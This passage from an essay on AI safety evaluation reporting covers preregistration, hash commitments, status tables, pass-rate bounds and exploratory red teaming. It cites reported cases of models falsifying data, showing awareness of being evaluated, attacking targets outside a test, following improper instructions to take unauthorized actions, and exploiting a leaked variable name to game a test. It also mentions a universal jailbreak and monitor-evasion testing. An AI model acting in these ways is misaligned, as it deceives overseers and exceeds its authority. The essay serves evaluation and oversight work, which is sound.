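Anthropic's reason for not naming evaluations is much weaker here, because a plan written shortly before testing one model only has to cover what the company already knows how to measure, while a framework has to cover models that nobody has trained yet. Developers that test throughout training face a harder choice, because they may have no chance to fix the list before the first result. They could freeze a separate list for the release candidate and note in it which results they had already seen.

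Testers may still need to change a frozen list if they find a broken question set, lose a laboratory booking or discover a danger nobody had considered. For each change, Larkmoor should log the reason and the approval, which IEEE 829's deviation policy calls for, as well as the date, the old and new wording, and whether anyone had already seen a result from the test. Removing a question set because its answer key is wrong looks more suspicious after the model has scored badly on it than before.

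Tests added to the list later need dates too. Without them, Larkmoor could respond to one alarming result by adding five easy tests that the model passes, then report that it did more testing than planned.

Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal's original wording, the date the company set it, the target date and the outcome. On February 19, 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company committed to judging the outcome in a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic records that it completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the current roadmap on October 19.

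A reader can therefore compare what the company planned with what it says it did, even after the goal is no longer on the main page. Anthropic also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Both practices would suit a list of planned evaluations, because a developer whose trial falls behind schedule may be tempted to change the listed trial to an expert panel.

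### Preregistration

Scientists call such a plan a preregistration when they record it, usually in a public registry, before they collect data. The practice is well established in medicine and psychology, and McCaslin and colleagues bring part of it into AI reporting. They ask whether a report gives "falsification" conditions, meaning results that would show a conclusion to be wrong, and whether it says if those conditions were preregistered.

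Larkmoor's condition might be that its claim about beginners fails if the gap in the laboratory trial reaches 15 points. A reader who knows that the company set this number in advance can give the conclusion more weight. But the checklist's question covers only the conditions behind a conclusion, not the full list of tests. Larkmoor could preregister conditions for its question set, report them faithfully and never mention the laboratory trial. As the checklist is worded, Larkmoor could also answer the second half of the question by admitting that it had preregistered nothing.

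Reuel and colleagues looked for links to preregistrations across 635 benchmarks and found none. Their collection holds more than 100,000 public results from 5,816 models. The field for an evaluation plan was empty for every test in which a model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps toward a goal. These figures probably understate how much planning goes on, because the collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, which may not include a plan even when one exists. Still, a reader who starts from the public results will almost never find the plan behind a score.

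The gap results partly from how Evaluation Cards work. The researchers list preregistration among the good practices they drew from a review of 52 papers, and they preregistered that review. But they built the cards mainly from information already in published sources, because earlier reporting schemes that required evaluators to fill in new forms had failed. They write that commitments made before a test belong in preregistration systems that the cards can link to, and they cite PREP-Eval, a system designed for AI evaluations.

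This makes the cards easier to adopt but less useful for finding missing tests. A card can show that a published score lacks a model setting or a link to a plan, but if Larkmoor never publishes the laboratory trial, there is no score to attach a warning to. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which creates gaps that are "extremely difficult to define," but a preregistered list would define them.

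### Committing to a plan without showing it

Companies can have good reasons for not publishing a plan in advance. The plan might reveal an upcoming release to competitors, or describe experiments that would help someone make a weapon. Larkmoor could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan in June, which would let it prove later that it had fixed the plan by then.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash.

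Larkmoor would hash the plan file on the day it freezes the plan, then publish the hash somewhere that records the date and that the company cannot edit. After release, it would publish the file itself. Anyone could then hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. A match would show that the plan had not changed since June.

Larkmoor should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a competitor who suspects what a short plan contains could hash likely versions until one matches. Larkmoor should also announce that there is only one official plan for each model. Without that commitment, it could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that fits the tests it ran.

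Larkmoor could go further and hash each entry separately, with its own random string. The public would then know in June that the plan had, say, 24 entries. In October the company could reveal 22 of them and explain that the other two describe dangerous experiments. Readers would know that those two tests had been on the list without learning what they were.

A hash can't make a company reveal its plan, and it doesn't show whether the plan is any good. The entry about "appropriate human testing" could be hashed just as easily as BIO-07. Depositing the text with a third party, such as a government AI security institute, helps with both problems. The institute could read the plan, object to vague entries and publish it on an agreed date even if Larkmoor had lost interest. McCaslin and colleagues already propose such a body for sensitive details of completed tests. The institute would need staff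 who understand the evaluations and enough independence to publish against the company's wishes. Larkmoor could also publish the hash when it deposits the plan, so that anyone can check that the text the institute later releases is the one it received.

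## Recording what happened to each planned evaluation and what follows for release

A developer with a frozen plan can put a status table in its system card, with one row for each planned evaluation. Each row states what happened to the evaluation, why, and how that affects the conclusion that depends on it. Developers already publish some of this information, but in scattered places. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) discloses in half a sentence about infrastructure problems that six of the 40 challenges in a hacking benchmark never ran.

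Eight statuses cover most cases:

| Status | Reason to record | Effect to record |
|---|---|---|
| Run as planned | None needed, but give the model version, date and number of trials | Whether the result met the criterion in the plan |
| Run on an earlier checkpoint | Why testers did not use the release model | What changed in the model afterwards, and whether the change would raise or lower the score |
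| Run with fewer trials | Why testing stopped early | The failure rate that the smaller number can still rule out |
| Run but uninformative | What spoiled the test, such as a maximum score or a model that recognized it | Which conclusion has lost its support |
| Inferred from a related model | How the two models are related | Evidence that results carry over from one to the other |
| Replaced | What was wrong with the old test | What each test measures that the other does not |
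| Deferred until after release | Why the test could not finish in time | The new date, and what limits the danger until then |
| Dropped | Why nobody will run it | Which danger now has less evidence, or none |

One test can have two statuses, for example when it is run on an early checkpoint and also stopped halfway. Its row should then list both. If the developer withholds a test's result, the test's status stays the same, and another column can show who has seen the result.

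### Changes to grading, pass marks and model versions

"Run as planned" should mean the same questions, the same grading and the same pass mark. Developers often have good reasons to change the grading. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in browser software, could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause. OpenAI therefore had an AI agent audit each attempt as well, disclosed the change and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. A status table should still record the new grader as a deviation, because scores from the two graders are not comparable.

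The score that would cause concern can change with less notice. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50 percent on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target. In September, it wrote that it had used 30 percent "in the past," which is stricter. Over the same period, the threshold for a DNA design test became more lenient, rising from 80 to 90 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and 11 percent on the two tests, so neither change affected the outcome, but a reader has to compare the two cards to notice the changes.

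A change of checkpoint can matter more. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that it did worse than its preview version on several tests in the system card. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, and that the released model was better. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had labeled those results as o1's. He had finished a first draft before realizing that many of the scores belonged to a different version. He asked OpenAI which ones, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

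Roon said that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well than the released model. If so, the released model would probably have scored higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or autonomous work, so the published scores cannot rule out a danger. The status table should therefore give the likely direction of the difference as well as the checkpoint's name. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, better instruction-following could raise or lower the score.

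OpenAI has since become more open about this. It reports that SecureBio tested two earlier checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that "differ slightly" from the deployed model, and that SecureBio plans to repeat the tests. Differences between versions can be larger, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can check by running one short test on both versions. If the scores match, the earlier checkpoint's result on a longer test probably carries over, at least for closely related abilities.

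### What fewer trials cost

Suppose Larkmoor plans 300 trials to test whether its model deletes a user's files without permission. The model never does so in the first 60, and the team stops there because it needs the computers for something else. A report of "no failures" would be accurate after either 60 or 300 trials without a deletion, but 60 are much weaker evidence.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, Larkmoor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. With no failures in 60 trials, that upper bound is about 5 percent.

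If the plan required a failure rate below 1 percent, the shorter test has not met the requirement, even though it recorded no failures. A model that fails 2 percent of the time would get through 60 trials without a failure about 30 percent of the time, but through 300 only about once in 400 attempts.

This matters for rare behavior, which a shortened test can miss. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, such as by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI reports that Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 60 runs would have had about a 79 percent chance of seeing no such attacks.

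The rule also requires independent trials. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, in 100 simulated runs, each with 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. No attack succeeded. Counting all 16,600 attack emails as separate trials puts the success rate below about 0.02 percent per email. But an agent that spots one attack may be more alert to the next 165, so this figure may not apply to someone who receives a single malicious email. Counting each run as one trial is safer and gives a limit of about 3 percent per run. OpenAI also tried 2,638 attacks on agents that had not seen an earlier attack, and none succeeded. Those attacks came from 100 chains in which each attempt built on the last, so they were not fully independent either.

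Leaving out part of a benchmark is a different problem from repeating the same test fewer times. The hacking benchmark with six missing challenges was CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to break into web applications. OpenAI said it had trouble porting the benchmark to its own systems. If a model solved 30 of the 34 challenges that ran, its score would be 88 percent. On all 40, it could have solved 30 to 36, or 75 to 90 percent. The missing six may also differ from the rest, since an application that is hard to install might be harder or easier to attack.

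### Tests that ran but settled little

A test stops being useful for measuring progress when every new model gets the maximum score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Memory may have helped, since on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and successfully exploited that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, where Astra's success rate was 31.5 percent.

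A maximum score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more capable it is or whether it is more capable than its predecessor. The status table should make clear that a maximum score does not support a developer's claim that a model is below some higher level of danger.

A test can also become unreliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In about half the samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior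 were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The row that reports the 17 in 10,000 should also include Apollo's conclusion. The rule of three doesn't help here, because more trials narrow the estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test but don't reduce the uncertainty about its ordinary behavior. Larkmoor's practical remedy would be a more realistic test or evidence from monitoring after release.

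### Borrowing a result from a related model

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. It inferred that the level would be similar for Fable 5, which has different safeguards, because they are "the same underlying model." This reasoning is sound for traits that come from the model itself, but it would be weak for a test of whether users can obtain dangerous biological advice, because the different safeguards could change the result.

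OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation, run in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could change the risk or the safeguards needed. In the thezvi post *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz considered this fine in most cases.

The separate tests give some idea of how well the proxy works. On a set of questions about practical laboratory know-how, GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80 percent expert baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro passed it with 81.67 percent. In biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than its predecessor and Pro scored 8.29 points higher. Both gains were far below the 30 percent jump that OpenAI had set in advance as the threshold for investigation. OpenAI was right to test Pro in these areas, but the differences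 make the proxy less convincing for tests that OpenAI ran only on GPT-5.5. A row marked "inferred" should therefore list the tests run on both models and the differences in their scores.

OpenAI had a better reason for skipping one hacking test on Pro. GPT-5.5 had already saturated the test, so running it on a more powerful setting could hardly have shown anything new.

Developers also infer results for a weaker model from a stronger one. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, for the Critical level of biological capability. It explained that Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the lower level, High. The High tests are about troubleshooting laboratory work, while the Critical tests involve predictions such as how a mutation will change a protein. A model that is weaker on the High tests is not always weaker on the Critical ones. On one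 Critical test, predicting how a virus and its host will evolve, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the danger threshold than Astra did. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold on all four Critical tests, scoring 0.30 against a threshold of 0.60 on one of them. Luna would have to beat it by a good margin to cause concern, so the inference is probably correct. OpenAI also published enough numbers for readers to check it.

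Anthropic makes similar comparisons, although it also tests the smaller models directly. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A few weeks earlier, it said that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier.

These comparisons work much better for a model's capabilities than for its behavior. OpenAI ran a test in which agents could find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Astra never followed them, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model in the same family, carried out the unauthorized actions in 11 percent of the samples where it found the board. If OpenAI had tested only Astra and inferred how the other models behave, it would have missed Sol's unauthorized actions.

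### Replaced, deferred and dropped tests

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced two tests of biological design and published results from the old tests one last time. Its explanation is a good model for a status table. Each question in the protein-binding test had five candidates, exactly one of which worked, but the number that worked was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some checkpoints inferred it from a variable whose name included "single_true." The DNA test used another program's predictions to grade a model's designs, so a high score might only have shown that the model had learned to imitate that program's mistakes.

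The three new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which deals with the second problem. But OpenAI describes their thresholds as preliminary and says they were difficult to set, even with a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests in the current set measure the model's ability to predict something, whereas the DNA test measured its ability to design something. Replacing the tests probably improved the evidence overall, but it left OpenAI without an automated test of design in this group, which is the kind of loss the "effect" column exists to record.

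OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because recent models had saturated them, and retired a third, VulnLMP, "in favor of" newer benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Five months earlier, OpenAI had called VulnLMP its "most open-ended internal evaluation for frontier cyber risk" and had cited it as evidence that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical level. Dropping a test that important deserves a fuller explanation. OpenAI was evidently not seeking a better result in this case, because it concluded from the new tests that Astra had reached the Critical level.

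Some explanations for leaving out a test are incomplete. OpenAI removed two tests that used images, on illicit behavior and attack planning, because its tests of disallowed content already measured those harms. It did not say whether the remaining tests included images, so readers cannot tell whether it still tests harmful requests in photographs. OpenAI also did not test how well GPT-6 Luna can control its own written reasoning, explaining in the appendix on that model that this was "in line with previous system cards." Having left a test out before is not a reason to leave it out again. The row should state the original reason, which may have been a good one.

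A status table should give a new date for each deferred test. UK AISI could not complete some of its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving as an agent. OpenAI published the institute's explanation that it therefore has less clarity about whether the model could bypass monitors in practice. That covers most of what the table requires, but it doesn't include a date for finishing the work. Two monitoring tests that OpenAI discontinued in April until it could improve them also have no new date. A simple rule would be to mark any test without a new date as dropped, and to change the status if someone later schedules it.

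### A sample from Larkmoor's table

Here are four rows Larkmoor might publish. BIO-07 is its six-week laboratory trial with volunteers, which the company must run if the upper end of the confidence interval on BIO-02 is above 60 percent.

| Test | Status | Reason | Effect on the conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO-02, virology questions | Run as planned | None | The score was 52 percent and the interval reaches 62, so BIO-07 is required | See BIO-07 |
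| BIO-04, expert red teaming | Run on an earlier checkpoint | The experts were free only in August | Later training improved laboratory troubleshooting, so the experts' ratings may be too low | Two experts repeat five scenarios on the release model by November 15 |
| BIO-07, laboratory trial | Deferred | The checkpoint was late and the laboratory gave the slot away | There is no direct evidence that beginners get little help | Finish by January 31, with stricter safeguards until then |
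| CYB-03, file deletion | Run with fewer trials (60 of 300) | The team needed the computers for another test | The result rules out a failure rate of 5 percent, but not the 1 percent in the plan | Run the other 240 by November 1 |

Larkmoor's staff could write these rows in an afternoon. The fourth column is the difficult one, because it may contradict the card's summary. If the biology chapter concludes that the model gives beginners little help, someone has to change either that conclusion or the BIO-07 row.

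### What a pass rate hides

Suppose Larkmoor's full plan has 40 evaluations, and that a test counts as passed if its result meets the plan's criterion for release without extra safeguards. By release day, the results are as follows:

| Status | Planned | Passed | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in full on the release model | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Run on an earlier checkpoint (4) or with fewer trials (3) | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
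| Replaced | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Deferred | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dropped | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 29 | 2 | 9 |

Larkmoor could correctly announce that the model passed 29 of 31 evaluations, or 94 percent. But that figure represents the whole plan only if the nine missing tests would have gone about as well as the others. That is doubtful, since the tests developers drop under pressure tend to be slow, expensive ones such as laboratory trials, and those often provide the most direct evidence about a danger.

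Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. Counting every missing test as a failure gives a lower bound of 29 of 40, or 72.5 percent, and counting every missing test as a pass gives an upper bound of 38 of 40, or 95 percent. If the 31 results are right, the share of the plan that the model would pass must lie between these bounds. The gap between them is always the number of missing tests divided by the number planned, here 9/40, or 22.5 percentage points. Larkmoor can narrow it only by running the missing tests, not by running more trials of the tests it has already run.

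OpenAI already applies this reasoning to refusals. Astra scored 63 percent on OpenAI's 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, but it refused to answer many of them. OpenAI therefore also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct, and got 90 percent. The danger threshold of 80 percent fell between the two scores, and OpenAI used the higher one. Larkmoor could treat its missing tests with the same caution.

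A stricter reader might count only the 24 tests that ran in full on the release model. The lower bound then falls to 23 of 40, or 57.5 percent, and the upper bound rises to 39 of 40, or 97.5 percent. The upper bound rises because one of the seven weaker results left out was a failure. Leaving them out is a legitimate way to measure uncertainty, but Larkmoor shouldn't use it to dismiss the failure. If an earlier checkpoint failed a test, the company needs to show that the release model passes it.

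If Larkmoor ran the three replacement tests and the model passed them all, the company might want to count them. A reader who accepts them as equivalent to the original tests would raise the lower bound from 29 to 32 of 40, or 80 percent, while other readers would keep it at 29. Readers can do either calculation if the table lists both the old and new tests.

Even careful bounds on the total can mislead if the missing tests belong together. Suppose the plan covers four dangers, and all four dropped tests concern biological help for beginners:

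| Danger | Planned | Passed | Failed | Unknown | Bounds on share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological help for beginners | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 100% |
| Cyberattacks | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 83 to 92% |
| Sabotage by the model | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 79 to 100% |
| Automated AI research | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80 to 90% |

The total is still 29 of 31, but Larkmoor has no test results on whether its model helps beginners make a biological weapon. If it had instead dropped one test for each danger, the headline figure would be the same, but the company would have some evidence about all four. This is a good reason to publish the bounds for each danger and leave out the overall percentage, or at least print it below them.

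A pass rate also gives every test equal weight, but one failure in a six-week laboratory trial may matter more than ten passes on question sets. The release decision should depend on the individual rows, especially the failures and the gaps.

### Deciding whether to release

Larkmoor now has to decide what to do about the four dropped biology tests. It has four reasonable choices, and the best one depends mainly on how much harm a model that would fail those tests could do.

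The company can delay the release until the tests are finished. This is the safest course if the possible harm is severe and no safeguard would reliably prevent it. It is also the most expensive, and a manager facing a launch date will find reasons to oppose it. Larkmoor could make the decision easier by marking some entries in the plan as blocking, so that release has to wait for them. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment evaluations for Astra's internal use, then restricted deployment for a period before letting more of its staff use the model as a coding agent.

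Larkmoor can instead release the model with restrictions, much like the conditional pass in IEEE's standard. The simplest way is to treat the model as if it had failed the missing tests. Larkmoor would apply its stricter biological safeguards now and relax them only if the laboratory trial turns out well. OpenAI similarly treats Astra as having High biological capability as a precaution, and notes that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. This approach gives the developer a reason to finish testing, because it can't relax the restrictions until it does. But the restrictions have to address the danger the missing tests were meant to measure. Limiting hacking requests, for example, wouldn't make up for missing biology tests. Someone also has to test whether the restrictions work.

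If the likely harm is smaller, Larkmoor might release the model with a promise to finish the tests by a set date. It should name the person responsible and state what will happen if it misses the date. For example, it could commit to ending biology access for unverified users if it has not published the trial's result by January 31. By comparison, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the deployed model and would report any differences "as needed." It gave no date, and with that wording, silence could mean either that SecureBio found no differences or that it never reran the tests. A dated promise is also much less useful if people can download the model, because the developer cannot take back the copies if the trial goes badly.

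Finally, Larkmoor can accept the gap. This makes sense when a test would be expensive and could hardly change the decision, but a developer may also accept a gap because it has run out of time. The GPT-5.5 card shows what accepting a gap involves. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Developing it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final ones worked.

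OpenAI released the model anyway. The final safeguards had blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its outside red-teaming campaigns had found and verified, and its Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient. The decision may have been reasonable, but those campaigns were separate from UK AISI's work, so blocking their jailbreaks does not show that UK AISI's method had stopped working. A status table would list the evaluation as "deferred" if UK AISI had a date for another attempt and "dropped" if it did not.

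One named person with the authority to stop the release should sign each row where Larkmoor accepts a gap. A committee can advise, but if it approves the decision as a group, each member can later say that someone else was responsible for the biology tests. The approver should write down what is unknown, why the company is going ahead, and what new evidence would change the decision. The approval should expire when Larkmoor releases its next model, so that someone has to justify the gap again.

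## Reporting tests that cannot be listed in advance

A status table accounts only for tests that someone planned. Larkmoor could run all 40 evaluations in its plan exactly as written, and its model could still have a dangerous ability that none of the 40 measures. Software testers can often calculate how much of a program their tests reached by counting its parts, but nobody knows how to count everything a general-purpose AI model might do. Much of the most useful safety testing is also exploratory, which means testers come up with the individual tests as they work.

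### Where software coverage gets its denominator

The denominator of a coverage percentage can come from the program itself as well as from a test plan. ISO/IEC/IEEE gives examples of items that testers can count, such as executable lines of code and transitions between program states. Anyone with the program and the tests can check the percentage.

Testers almost never try every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Testers therefore pick a much smaller set of tests and can often still calculate what that set covers.

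A program with ten settings, each with four possible values, has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A tester might instead aim to cover every pair of values, so that for any two settings, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. Any two settings have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and each test contains only one of them, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten settings, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs to cover.

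A covering array is a set of tests that includes every pair. Finding the smallest one is computationally hard, but IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains that practical tools can build arrays that are nearly as small. For ten settings with four values each, 16 tests are slightly too few, but a few dozen are plenty.

The tester can prove the result by checking off all 720 pairs. The same count works for tests chosen another way. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to measure the share of combinations that any set of tests covers. Twenty tests picked at random would cover about 72 percent of the pairs on average, since each pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in any one test and 1 − (15/16)²⁰ is about 0.72. The tester could then list the roughly 200 missing pairs.

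Covering pairs is worthwhile because nearly all software failures come from interactions between a few settings. The tests could still miss a bug that needs five particular values at once, but the tester would know that the tests had not systematically covered combinations of five.

Full coverage doesn't prove that a program works. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledges that testers rely on simplified models of the system that can be incomplete, so they may miss defects even when testing appears finished. The coverage figure is still useful because everybody agrees on its denominator.

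### What is missing for a general-purpose model

The hospital's supplier could take its four tests from the list of functions the hospital ordered, but Larkmoor has no complete list of what its model can do. Training produces abilities that nobody asked for, and the company discovers many of them by testing. It can write rules for the model's behavior, but a rule against helping people make weapons doesn't list all the ways of helping. ISO/IEC/IEEE notes that even after a test is run, human experts cannot tell whether some AI systems passed, because the systems are so complex.

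The inputs have no practical limit either. If a model reads tokens (fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Software with 2¹²⁸ possible inputs also has far too many to try, but a tester can expect to catch most bugs by covering every pair of input values. Nobody has shown that a model's failures depend on just two or three features of a prompt. A jailbreak may depend on every turn of a long story. An agent may also work for days, reading files and web pages that strangers wrote.

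Larkmoor could choose its own settings to vary, such as the type of danger, the language, the user's claimed profession and the length of the conversation. With ten settings and four values for each, a few dozen prompts would cover every pair of values from different settings. This would be worth doing because it might reveal that nobody had tried a hacking request in Arabic, for example. But the coverage figure would only measure how many pairs Larkmoor had tested among the settings and values it had thought of. If it forgot to include images, it could reach 100 percent without testing the model on any.

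Neuron coverage avoids this problem by counting parts of the model itself. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines it as the share of units in a neural network that become active during testing. A network has a fixed number of units, so the denominator is exact. But a harmless question about cooking might activate many of the same units as a request for a weapon, so high neuron coverage would be weak evidence that testers had found the model's worst behavior.

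Red-teaming results also depend on who does the testing, unlike a check of whether a line of code runs. A skilled and patient tester finds things that a hurried one misses. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If they had stopped after four, OpenAI might truthfully have reported that red teaming found no such jailbreak. The row "expert red teaming: run as planned" could describe either the four-hour or the six-hour campaign.

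Finally, exploratory testers invent tests as they go. When a tester follows up on an odd answer, the next prompt depends on that answer, so a plan that Larkmoor froze in June can't include that prompt.

Suppose Larkmoor's status table accurately shows that all 40 evaluations were run in full on the release model and that it passed them all. After release, a customer sets dozens of copies of the model to work on the same files. The copies start leaving notes for one another. One note recommends skipping a slow security check, and other copies follow the advice. No evaluation had put two copies in the same folder, so the table has no row for this danger and nothing to show that a row is missing.

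### The dispute over ISO 29119

Software testers have this problem too, because specifications are never complete and users regularly find bugs that no test plan anticipated. Exploratory testers have made similar arguments for decades, often against the standards that an AI developer might copy.

One critic was Cem Kaner, a testing specialist who had helped IEEE with its standards. In *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* (Kaner, 2014), he described his experience of IEEE's software engineering standards since 1983 as "uniformly negative." He thought the committees served groups that profit from selling or teaching simple processes, even wasteful ones, and he left IEEE in protest around 2010.

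IEEE 829 also had less prominent critics. One tester, commenting on James Bach's *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (2014), recalled using the standard to write a test plan for a customer because a training course had told her to. The customer had asked for a plan but took no interest in it, and really wanted help with the testing. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates a common complaint.

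The argument intensified in August 2014, when the International Society for Software Testing started a petition against ISO 29119, the series that replaced IEEE 829. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) quotes another critic, James Christie, who objected that the standard demanded heavy documentation in advance. He considered most of this effort wasted and a distraction from useful preparation. He also feared that buyers and lawyers would write compliance into contracts, making a voluntary standard compulsory in practice.

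Kaner similarly worried that if a client sued a tester for bad advice, a standard would make it easier for a judge to treat the approved method as the competent one. A tester who thought the standard was nonsense might then lose the case even if they were right.

James Bach objected mainly to how ISO produced the standard. He belongs to the context-driven school, whose members hold that good testing practice depends on the project. He argued that the committee had reached agreement by excluding this school, since its members would never accept "any simplistic standard based on templates or simple formulae." Christie added in a comment that ISO's own rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group concerned.

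Andrew Banks, a member of the British panel that follows the ISO working group, defended the standard against these objections in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* (Banks). He wrote that the earlier IEEE and British standards had never been mandatory and that nothing in the new one prevents people from using other methods. He could not see how anyone could test formally without a specification, test cases and recorded results. He also wrote that a formal testing environment is no place for experiment and unconventional methods.

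According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO's national members later reviewed the standard's part on documentation and agreed to keep it, though some suggested improvements. IEEE describes the current templates as suitable for both scripted and unscripted testing. *ISO 29119-3*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes two model companies in the standard, one that follows a traditional process and conforms in full, and one that works in an agile way and decides what to document according to risk. A team that relies mainly on exploratory testing may still achieve only tailored conformance, which means it has to describe what it left out and get agreement.

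The critics were right that completed forms don't make testing good, and an AI developer that spent its last week before release filling in a status table instead of testing would prove their point. But they mostly objected to documents that testers write in advance for people on the same project, who, unlike readers of a system card, can ask the testers what happened. Their objection also has little bearing on a six-week laboratory trial, which needs a detailed plan anyway. It is a good reason not to script red teaming in advance, but red teamers can still report afterwards what they did.

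### Charters, sessions and debriefs

Some exploratory testers had already worked out how to do this. In *Session-Based Test Management* (2000), Jonathan Bach describes a method he developed with his brother James, who later opposed ISO 29119. They were leading an exploratory team for a demanding client and needed to know every day what the team had tested. When asked in a meeting, some testers replied, in effect, "I tested stuff," while others gave detailed notes.

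The brothers divided the work into sessions. Each session starts from a charter, a short written mission that describes what to test or what problems to look for. In the article's example, the tester's charter is to analyze the View menu of a mapping program and report on areas of risk. It doesn't specify which buttons to press.

The tester then works for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or phone calls, and keeps a log called a session sheet. The sheet records the charter, the start time, the tester's name, notes, bugs, unanswered questions, and roughly how the tester divided the time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. Testers may leave the charter to pursue something that looks important, but they record how much of the session they spent on this "opportunity" testing.

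Afterwards the manager debriefs the tester. They discuss what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it. The manager can question a vague entry while the tester still remembers the session. A program then checks all the sheets and adds up the figures.

The team kept unstarted charters in a folder nicknamed the hopper. The hopper is the closest thing in exploratory testing to IEEE 829's list of tests not executed. When a client asked for something extra, Bach could point to the hopper and ask which charter the request should displace.

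The team could also use the totals to see how much testing it had time for. Over two months, the testers spent 61 percent of their time outside sessions and completed about two sessions a day instead of the expected three. In another of Bach's examples, a team has time for 200 more sessions in four weeks, the product has 25 major areas, and programmers deliver two new versions a week. That allows one session per area for each version, so a manager who wants more sessions on one area has to take them from another.

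Bach acknowledges that a persuasive tester could mislead the manager, a biased manager could distort the figures, and some testers get far more done in 90 minutes than others. When the brothers tried dropping the debriefs, the session sheets got worse and the figures became meaningless. The figures are rough in any case, and the three shares of time on the article's sample sheet add up to 110 percent.

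### A red-teaming campaign in sessions

Larkmoor could organize red teaming in the same way. One of its charters might be: "Pose as a student whose cell cultures keep dying, and try to get advice that would also help someone grow a dangerous virus. Use photographs." The tester chooses the prompts, but a reader can tell what the session was for.

Suppose the company writes 40 charters before the campaign and plans one session for each. Completed sessions last 90 minutes, and testers give up on an abandoned one after half an hour. The system card could then include this table:

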